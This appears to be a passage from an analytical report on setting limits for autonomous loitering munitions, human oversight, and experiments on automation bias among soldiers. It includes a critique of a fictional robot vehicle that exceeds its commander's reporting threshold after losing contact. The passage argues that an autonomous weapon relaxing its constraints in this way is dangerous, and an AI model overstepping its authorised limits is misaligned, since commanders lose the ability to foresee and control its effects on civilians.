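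Area limits keep the weapon away from people and buildings that a strike would endanger even if it hit the right target. A strike on the upper road would endanger fewer of them than a strike beside the market. The commander should set the boundary some way inside the area she considers safe, to allow for blast, navigation errors and a target that keeps moving during the munition's final dive. It is easier to watch a small area and count what is in it, but the enemy may unload before reaching it or take a side track around it.

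A cap on engagements limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake before anyone notices. Even in the quiet hours, when 3 per cent of flags are wrong, the chance that at least one of four strikes hits a civilian vehicle is about one in eight. With two strikes, it is about one in sixteen. The actual risk is higher if one flaw affects every copy of the software, so the cap must cover all the munitions together. The commander should also space the launches so that somebody can watch the video of one strike before the next munition leaves. The drawback is that most of a twelve-vehicle convoy may get past while an operator asks for permission to continue.

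The limits work together, so a commander who tightens one can sometimes relax another. If tanks are the only targets and the army has closed the road to civilians, she could reasonably allow a longer search. Near the market, neither a short period nor a low cap makes up for a sensor that can't identify whose truck it has detected, so she should require an operator's approval or use something else.

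### When the authorisation ends

Every authorisation needs an expiry time, but some events should end it sooner:

- civilians appear where the plan had none;
- the system flags or strikes something it plainly should not have;
- anyone changes the software, the target profile or the settings;
- fog, dust or light moves outside the tested conditions;
- the enemy starts using decoys or different vehicles;
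- a ceasefire begins, or higher headquarters withdraws permission.

The commander should let any operator stop the attack when one of these events happens, without waiting for her. Before the attack restarts, someone with the authority to launch should look at the new situation and decide again. After a funeral procession has passed, for example, the road may look as it did before, but mourners could be walking home along it for the next hour.

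A munition cannot receive an order to stop if the enemy has jammed its radio link. Before setting a 30-minute active period, the commander should therefore consider whether she could justify letting the munition search for the last 29 minutes if its authorisation ended one minute after launch and she could not stop it. If she could not justify this, she should shorten the period or set the munition to break off as soon as it loses contact.

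### Writing the order

Subordinates can follow a limit only if they can see or measure whether they have reached it. "Avoid areas with a significant civilian presence" leaves a 20-year-old operator to decide at two in the morning what is significant. The brigade's order could instead read:

- **Purpose:** Stop enemy armour from reaching the front by the valley road.
- **Targets:** Tanks and armoured carriers. Do not attack trucks.
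- **Area:** The upper road from the quarry to the second bridge, and nothing more than 200 metres from it.
- **Period:** 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. on 12 March. Each munition searches for no more than 30 minutes.
- **Number:** Two strikes in total. Ask brigade before any further launch.
- **Before launch:** Watch the road by drone for ten minutes. Do not launch if you see a civilian or a civilian vehicle.
- **Lost link:** The munition breaks off and comes down in the marked field.
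- **Stop:** Any operator may stop the attack at any time. Stop it if you see civilians, an ambulance or an unexpected strike, or if you can no longer see the road clearly. Tell the brigade duty officer at once.

Each line of the written order corresponds to a setting in the munition, and the two can differ. An operator may type the wrong grid reference, or the software may use a different time zone from the order. A second person should compare the settings with the order before launch. The operators should also give what armies call a back-brief, repeating the order in their own words, because an operator who can recite "two strikes in total" may still think it means two for each munition.

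Orders can have too much detail. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed plan divided into phases nearly led to disaster for the British. She expects that people will need orders they can interpret to get the job done, while machines will need far more options spelled out in advance. The sample order follows the same principle by setting exact limits on the weapon while telling the operators the purpose and giving them wide freedom to be more careful than the order requires.

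### Devitt's advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, would turn this preparation into a formal document. She argues that some systems act too fast for a person to follow, while others do almost nothing for days, so the person watching stops paying attention. In both cases the person may be unable to make a responsible decision when it matters. She proposes that commanders make the decision earlier, when they have time to think.

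Her model is the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments doctors may give if the patient later becomes unable to decide. A commander would work through possible situations in a simulation that slows fast systems and speeds up slow ones to a human pace. Lawyers and experts in technology, simulation, decision-making and operations would help. The commander would then sign an advance control directive before deployment.

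The directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out and the laws that apply. It would record the commander's goals and the risks she accepts, and separate the functions for which the manufacturer is responsible from the behaviour she has authorised. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the system must keep. Devitt presents this list as indicative and leaves the details to each state. The list has no separate entry for civilians in the area or for events that end the authorisation, so the brigade would have to add both.

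The officer who signs needs to know the system intimately, while her superiors need a summary of its main decision points and limits. Devitt also borrows the principle of informed consent from medicine. She argues that a commander is not morally responsible for what follows if someone gave her only part of the facts to get her approval. That seems right for a commander who has been deceived. But a commander who signs knowing that the list of known failures is missing has made a choice, and her legal responsibility would depend on whether it was reasonable.

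Devitt concedes there is ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover every possibility in enough depth. War is no more predictable. She replies that an autonomous system, unlike a person, can be confined to the functions for which planning works and cannot change its mind about the agreement. But a munition that mistakes a vegetable truck for a carrier has also followed its instructions, as far as its software can detect. Her reply is convincing for short, narrow tasks but much less so for a long search over a busy road.

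The two kinds of directive also differ in who bears the risk. A patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander signs for risks to villagers who have not agreed to them. Devitt acknowledges that the commander is not in the same physical danger as a patient, though she may suffer moral injury or face legal consequences. Because others bear the danger, a state has good reason to demand better evidence before a commander signs than a doctor would demand of a patient.

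### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement drawn from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of giving subordinates a purpose and limits and letting them choose the method. They argue that constant human control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack. Instead, the commander would delegate to the machine within limits that engineers have certified beforehand.

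They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. It offers the commander three routes, and he picks one that is partly hidden from enemy drones. He tells it to put concealment before speed, to report if the risk of detection rises above normal, and to notify him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back to him and sets off. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. Its message to the commander does not get through, so it takes the detour without his reply. He approves when he learns of it, and the soldier arrives safely.

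Hepworth and colleagues consider this a success because the vehicle served the commander's intent when the detailed instructions no longer fitted. That is sensible behaviour for a vehicle carrying a casualty, but they also say that their model extends to all military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, where the same behaviour could be disastrous. A munition that has lost contact might follow a convoy past the second bridge because the commander's purpose was to stop the convoy. She had assessed the civilian risk only as far as the bridge, and her approval the next morning would not count as a precaution taken before the attack.

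The two proposals differ most over what a machine may do when the plan fails. Devitt would limit it to actions a person has authorised. Hepworth and colleagues would let it relax some constraints to achieve the purpose, and they accept that people may not always be able to predict its actions. A commander who has to foresee the effects of an attack can't accept that unpredictability in the choice of targets or the boundary of the area, though she could accept it in the choice of flight path inside the boundary.

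The fictional order would have been clearer if it had separated fixed limits from points at which the vehicle must report. It worded the 5 per cent figure as a reporting point, but Hepworth and colleagues later describe it as a limit set by the commander. An order for a weapon should make this distinction. For example, the munition may carry on after reporting that it is using more fuel than planned, but it must turn back at the edge of its area whether or not anyone answers.

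### Corn: responsibility at the approval stage

Corn (2016) doubts that a field commander has enough influence over an autonomous weapon for either kind of authorisation to be sufficient. After basic training, a soldier keeps learning from a commander who trains him, corrects him and sets the tone of the unit. An autonomous weapon is more like a soldier sent into battle the day he arrives from basic training, though even that soldier would learn something from his new unit. Because the commander has to take the weapon's judgement largely on faith, Corn concludes that the decisive stage is when officials develop, test and approve it.

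He wants national standards to require more confidence in the weapon than in a well-prepared soldier. He argues that engineers can examine software, whereas a soldier's flaws may stay hidden until he commits a crime. That was optimistic, since even experts often can't explain why current software labels an image as it does. His other reason is stronger. If the commander can't correct the weapon's decisions in the field, somebody must check the weapon more thoroughly before she receives it.

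Corn would also shift criminal liability to the official who approved a weapon if the weapon caused a breach of the law and its approval process had been objectively inadequate. He admits that current doctrine does not support this, because command responsibility depends on authority over subordinates, which procurement officials rarely have. The proposal resembles the one by Jenks and Roff described earlier, but Corn makes the approving official the main focus of the doctrine.

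He is largely right about test results, known failures and software changes. The brigade commander can produce this information only through a small local trial, and it would be unfair to blame her for a defect that officials knew about and withheld. The case for holding those officials accountable is stronger if approval is sometimes careless or rushed. In the American survey reported by KJZZ, four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which are non-binding guidance. The Pentagon also wants to speed up its lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Faster approval is not necessarily worse, but it may leave commanders more to check.

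Corn's argument goes too far if it suggests that little depends on the commander. In the invented example, 4 per cent of the approved software's flags are civilian in one place and 46 per cent in another, and procurement officials don't decide to send it to the second. Safety also depends heavily on location in one of Corn's own examples, the Phalanx gun, which defends American warships against missiles. It cannot tell civilians from combatants, but he considers it acceptable because almost nothing but an incoming missile would trigger it at sea. Corn was also thinking mainly of future weapons with something like human reasoning, whereas a loitering munition with a target profile leaves far more of the judgement to the person who sets its limits.

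To reduce the gap between the two stages, Devitt suggests involving commanders while engineers are still designing a system, so that they can influence its safeguards and the screens through which they will supervise it. A brigade commander who receives finished munitions in the middle of a war has missed that chance. The commander can still refuse a use for which the officials have provided no evidence. If they did provide the error rates, the commander cannot blame them for her own failure to order a traffic count.

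## What experiments show about trust in machine advice

If the commander lets her munitions attack tanks by themselves but has an operator approve each strike on a truck, she is relying on the operator to notice when the software is wrong. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, because people tend to rely too much on machines. Psychologists have studied that tendency since the 1990s, but seldom in soldiers. Several teams have now tested soldiers, with mixed results. In one large study from 2026, soldiers were less willing to act on advice from software than on advice from a human colleague.

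### Following, missing and rejecting

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it.

Errors of omission can have worse consequences than a missed tank. Suppose the brigade's software warns operators when a munition approaches a hospital on its list. An operator who has come to take the lack of a warning as proof that the area is clear may overlook a field hospital that opened yesterday and isn't on the list yet, even if its tents are visible on his screen. He has then failed to verify the target, although the software made no wrong recommendation.

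Relying on a machine is often right. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even elite pilots do. Reliance becomes bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy and the other evidence justify.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject machine output that they should follow. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

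A commander therefore can't treat distrust of machine advice as the safe error. It will usually spare people when the advice is to strike, but it may also lead an operator to kill someone the machine has classified as a civilian.

### Why people defer, and why they refuse

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that accepting a machine's advice saves effort. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, explains that psychologists often describe the brain as a "cognitive miser" that simplifies decisions whenever it can. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while checking it means finding the drone image, looking at the cargo and perhaps calling the intelligence officer. Armed forces buy the software partly to save this kind of work, so the commander has to decide which parts of the work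 her operators must still do.

Divided attention can have the same effect on an operator who does not especially trust the software. If he is watching four video feeds and answering a radio, he will look where the software points him and see less of everything else.

People also defer to computers because they seem objective, precise and advanced. Dobos and colleagues add "moral buffering", an idea they take from Mary Cummings's work on decision-support displays. Someone who leaves a decision to a machine can share the blame with it, or with the superiors who authorised its use, and so feel less guilt if the outcome is terrible. This gives an operator a motive not to look closely, and more time or a clearer picture would not remove that motive.

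Aversion to algorithms seems to have several causes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reviews research showing that ethical concerns increase people's reluctance when the decision carries high risks. People also resist algorithms they can't understand, even ones that produce better results than the alternative. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer familiar sources of information, above all their own eyes. They also cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

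### An aid that improved the average

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the right button for each of 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was not.

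The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map, and the students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

These students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed it against instruments that they knew to be accurate. If operators tell a commander that they don't trust the software, she therefore learns little about what they will do when they are busy.

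The aid nevertheless improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. All of the gain came from events that the aid handled properly. On the twelve where it failed, students with the aid were right fewer than six times, while the others were right almost every time. The total counts all mistakes equally, which makes sense for a simulator exercise but not for targeting, because a commander can't offset a farmer's death against a tank that her operators found sooner.

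The experiment compared people with and without the aid on identical events, so it is good evidence that the aid itself made them less watchful. It is weaker evidence about how often soldiers would make these errors, because the participants were students earning course credit and nobody could get hurt.

Skitka also distinguishes between errors of commission in which a person never looks at the other evidence and those in which he looks at it but gives it less weight than the machine's output. A larger image on the screen might help an operator who approves a strike without opening the image, but it won't help one who sees the vegetables and decides that the software must know better.

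### People who know a little about AI

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft, decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, and received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer.

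Participants with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards aversion. Automation bias was strongest among those with a little more background and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident. Participants also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

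The survey dates from 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly, so the survey included very few people who knew the subject well. The finding should still worry a commander whose operators have had one short course on the software, because the little they know may lead them to trust it too readily.

### Cadets and civilians

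Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin then repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant first learned to recognise aircraft from the shapes of the wings, wing tips and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then saw ten more pictures, with a limit of seven or ten seconds each. The researchers randomly varied the adviser, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Some rounds had no advice, for comparison. The main analysis covers the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check it.

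Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. But these percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent probability of following it (uncertainty range 4 to 12 per cent) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15 to 21 per cent), after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and background in AI. The ranges do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

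Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored almost twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of it. They were also more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. The experiment can't confirm that training made the difference, because it had no group of untrained cadets. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*).

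The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of the gap in how the two groups used advice may reflect skill at recognising aircraft more than good judgement about AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures give only a rough measure of skill.

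The result on algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They say they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds in total, and the AI was the adviser in about 44 per cent of rounds overall, which would give about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer after the AI confirmed it counts as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a participant may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

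Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. The description hardly affected the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. That is a good habit if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. If the brigade commander tells her operators that the munitions have passed extensive tests, they may follow the software more readily. If those tests took place in open desert, she should tell them that too.

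### Strikes that soldiers were less willing to approve

The cadets only had to identify aircraft. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to a real targeting decision in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where the expected civilian harm was high.

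Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants in an experiment were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This study is the most direct evidence so far on how soldiers treat software that recommends strikes. It counts against the common assumption that they will defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have repeated that assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

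Soldiers may prefer human advice to machine advice and still not check either properly. Suppose an officer considers 100 proposed strikes and would approve 90 if they came from colleagues but 80 if the same proposals came from software. He is more averse to the software, but if 30 of the proposals rest on bad intelligence, he would still approve at least 10 bad strikes on its advice and at least 20 on his colleagues'. The comparison shows which source he trusts more, but a commander also needs to know whether the officer trusts either too much.

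For the same reason, lower approval of the software's proposals may or may not be a mistake. Where a strike would kill many civilians, a soldier who wants better evidence first is doing what the law expects. His reluctance is an error only if the software's information was as good as the human officer's and he rejected it because of its source. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which sets out the research plan, mentions concern about who is accountable for AI errors as another possible reason for preferring human advice.

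Caution that depends on expected civilian harm can also fail when a software error hides that harm. If software mistakes a family's truck for a troop carrier on an empty stretch of the valley road, the operator may see a military target with no civilians nearby, so nothing on the screen prompts him to be more careful. *Black Box Warfare* gives a commander some reason to expect operators to hesitate over a strike beside the market, but less reason to expect it when the error has made the strike look harmless to civilians.

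### What explanations changed

In one of the two experiments, the researchers gave participants more detailed information about the recommendation. The abstract calls these additions "explainable AI" features, parts of a display that help people understand why the software reached its result. The features reduced aversion and encouraged participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. According to Shereshevsky, the extra detail eliminated the gap between advice from software and advice from human officers.

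This supports the suggestion that people resist algorithms partly because they can't see the reasons for their output. But closing the gap is an improvement only if the information deserves the extra trust. An explanation can be accurate about what the software detected, such as trucks travelling close together, and still lead an operator to mistake farmers for a supply column. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. So the commander should not treat higher approval rates after a new display is introduced as proof that the display works.

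### Labels that made no difference

Dobos and colleagues tested people who could see the target for themselves. In August and September 2024, they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The trainees could click to shoot or let the clip run to the end. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

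Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. The researchers found no statistically significant difference among decisions made with correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels, so the trainees seem to have judged the clips for themselves.

That protected them from wrong labels, but it also meant that correct labels did not noticeably help. In one series of clips, the trainees were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. A wrong decision with the camera meant shooting someone who posed no threat. In such a case, an operator who ignores a correct label may be as dangerous as one who follows a wrong one.

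The researchers had told the trainees that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. It is best read as a warning that people don't always take in what software shows them.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Skitka's students erred by following the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it. The Israeli personnel showed aversion by approving fewer strikes when software advised them than when a human did. The same person could do both, so *Black Box Warfare* doesn't refute Skitka.

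Workload probably explains more of the difference. Skitka's students had to keep steering while events appeared elsewhere on the screen, whereas the Australian trainees only had to watch one short scene. An operator who approves a single strike in a quiet command post is more like the trainees, but one who handles twenty alerts on a market morning is closer to the students.

The order in which people see the evidence and the advice may also matter. At West Point, cadets had to identify the aircraft before they saw the advice, so they already had an answer to defend. In the brigade's approval mode, the munition sends the image and a suggested identification together, so an operator may never form his own view. The low rate at which cadets followed wrong advice could therefore understate how often operators would follow it.

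High stakes seem to make people more cautious, as *Black Box Warfare* found and some civilian research suggests. But none of the experiments in this section raised the stakes and the workload at the same time, and a tired operator who cares deeply about civilians may still not have time to look for them.

People's trust also depends on how often the machine is right. At West Point, about half of the advice was wrong, whereas Skitka's aid was right on 88 of 100 events. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People probably stop checking a very good system because they almost never find a mistake. Better software may therefore lead to fewer errors overall, but a commander's operators may catch a smaller share of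 those that remain.

Experience can increase or reduce bias. A little knowledge was associated with more bias in the nine-country survey, while the better-informed cadets followed wrong advice less often. Experience with a particular system differs from general knowledge, because an operator may have seen that system succeed for a month or fail that morning.

### Fatigue, fear and repeated use

The West Point cadets received a small course bonus for taking the survey, which half of them finished within 12 minutes. Skitka's simulated flights lasted a little over an hour, with a break halfway through. No participant in these studies had been awake for 20 hours, come under fire or approved strikes every night for a month.

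Fatigue probably makes automation bias worse, since a tired person has more reason to save effort, but these experiments did not test that. The effect of fear is harder to predict. An operator whose friends are under attack may approve any target that looks like the enemy, while one who killed a farmer last week may refuse to approve an attack on even a clearly identified tank. The crew of the Vincennes rejected correct information under stress, so a commander shouldn't assume that pressure always makes people follow the machine's advice.

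A short experiment also can't reproduce the habits that operators form through long use. Participants who see ten pictures don't have time to learn that the software is nearly always right about tanks, or that it fails when the sun is low. Operators may therefore show more aversion during their first few nights with a new system and more automation bias later, although one conspicuous failure could reverse the change. This is a reasonable guess based on civilian research, but none of the military studies followed operators long enough to test it.

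Orders can make operators appear biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. They think early reports that operators using Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The brigade's operator who approved sixty recommendations at four seconds each may have trusted the software too much, or his company commander may have told him to clear the list before the convoy passed.

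The number of recommendations matters as much as how readily people accept each one. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that produces 50 a day. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that aversion to machine advice might do little to limit the total number of strikes. Officers who approved only one in ten of the software's proposals would still authorise about 1,800 strikes a year. Shereshevsky worries that, even if every strike were lawful, the restraint that once came from limited capacity would disappear.

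### Which error to expect

A commander can use the experiments to judge what to expect from her operators, but she should take into account the conditions in which they work. The table shows which error is more likely in several situations and how strong the evidence is.

| Situation in the brigade | Likelier error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software watches the road while the operator does other work | Missing what it does not flag | Fairly strong that this happens, but from students on a simulator |
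| The operator is busy and the software is usually right | Approving a wrong recommendation | Moderate, and mostly from civilians |
| The operator has time, and the screen shows high expected civilian harm | Rejecting a sound recommendation to strike | Moderate, from one large study of soldiers |
| The operator can see the target clearly and knows that labels may be wrong | Ignoring labels, including correct ones | Weak, from one small study |
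| The software has just made an obvious mistake | Rejecting its later advice, even when correct | Moderate for civilians, untested here in soldiers |
| The operator has used accurate software for weeks | Approving or missing its rare mistakes | Moderate for civilians, untested here in soldiers |

The commander should worry most about automation bias during long, busy periods with software that seldom fails, because operators are then least likely to notice an error. Aversion is more of a concern when the software is identifying civilians, or when no other source can observe the target. None of these studies supports a numerical prediction for a particular unit. The cadets' 8 per cent, for instance, comes from trained students looking at pictures of aircraft, so it can't be used to predict how often a tired operator will approve a strike on a civilian truck.

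She also can't recognise either error from the approval rate alone. On the market morning, about half the alerts are wrong, so an operator who approves nine out of ten is approving many he should reject. Between one and four in the morning, only about 3 per cent are wrong, so an operator who approves half the alerts is probably letting tanks through.

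## Training operators and commanders

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot defends troops and bases against missiles and aircraft, using radar to track objects and software to classify them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. Several investigations examined what the crews had learned before the war, so they are useful to commanders training their own operators.

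### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft normally answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

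If the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air. The British board of inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but the US Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms.

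Commanders then added a safeguard, which Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars*. Batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

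The official findings on the crews differed. US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the pilot's father, an Air Force veteran, told reporters he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

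### Trust that suited a different war

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The crews had learned to trust software whose largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but they used it with many friendly aircraft overhead.

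The arithmetic is the same as in the valley road example. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones, so roughly three alerts in ten would have been wrong.

The board wanted operators to have more control over engagements, which meant changing the software, displays and training together. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the board also wanted exercises to contain "unbriefed surprises". The Army's own inquiry had criticised Patriot training for "rote drills". Hawley and his co-authors warn that a trainee can pass every separate task in such a drill and still not understand the air battle.

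They also compared training times. An American officer could qualify to control a battery's engagements after about eight months, half of that on the job. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, including service in a unit, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40. The comparison suggests that the US Army regarded the job as much simpler than others did. It does not cover mistakes, so it does not prove that longer training would have saved either aircraft.

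### What each role requires

The F/A-18 order shows why training only the operators is not enough. The officer who gave it either did not know or did not remember what the system would do once the launchers were ready. The table lists what the brigade's people should be able to do, with an exercise to test each of them.

| Role | Needed ability | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Notice when the software is wrong or has missed something, and override it in the time available | Video with planted errors, at the pace of a busy shift |
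| Commander | Question a recommendation, read a test report and predict what the system will do with an order | Given "96 per cent accuracy" and the error rates, ask for a traffic count and work out how many flagged vehicles are civilian |
| Legal adviser | Find out which facts are missing before giving advice | A strike plan that omits the target profile and what the munition does if it loses contact |

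Researchers have tested several ways of training people in the operator's position. The experiments below did not test commanders reading reports or lawyers reviewing plans, so those two exercises are based on the duties of the job rather than on proof that they work.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process while doing other tasks. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid missed, while the others were only told that it might fail.

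Participants who had experienced missed alarms in training relied less blindly on the alarm afterwards and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than other participants did, and the training did not reduce errors of commission. They seem to have learned to distrust only the function that had failed.

If the brigade's exercises include only vehicles that the software fails to flag, its operators may still accept "troop carrier" as the label for a vegetable truck. They need to experience both missed vehicles and wrong labels. The experiment is more useful than a quiz about automation because it measured what people did, but it was small and did not involve soldiers at work.

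### Making people answerable

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed similar demands on professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found no significant effect on their performance.

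When the researchers looked at the results again, they found that pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. That does not show that feeling accountable makes people check, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. The earlier *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports its results in terms of how accountable people felt. None of these experiments tested soldiers, and Wilkins, in a later thesis, found surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with machines.

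Operators already know that they may be held responsible for a civilian's death, so another speech about responsibility may achieve as little as it did with the pilots. Commanders could instead pick a few approvals from each exercise, including correct ones, and ask the operators what they looked at before deciding. Commanders should also be careful about asking for explanations of delays, because an operator who has to explain every delay but never an approval has a reason to approve quickly.

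### Teaching how the software works

A course on AI can raise scores on a test of AI knowledge without changing how people use AI systems. The West Point comparison cannot show whether such courses improve soldiers' decisions, and the nine-country survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may worsen automation bias.

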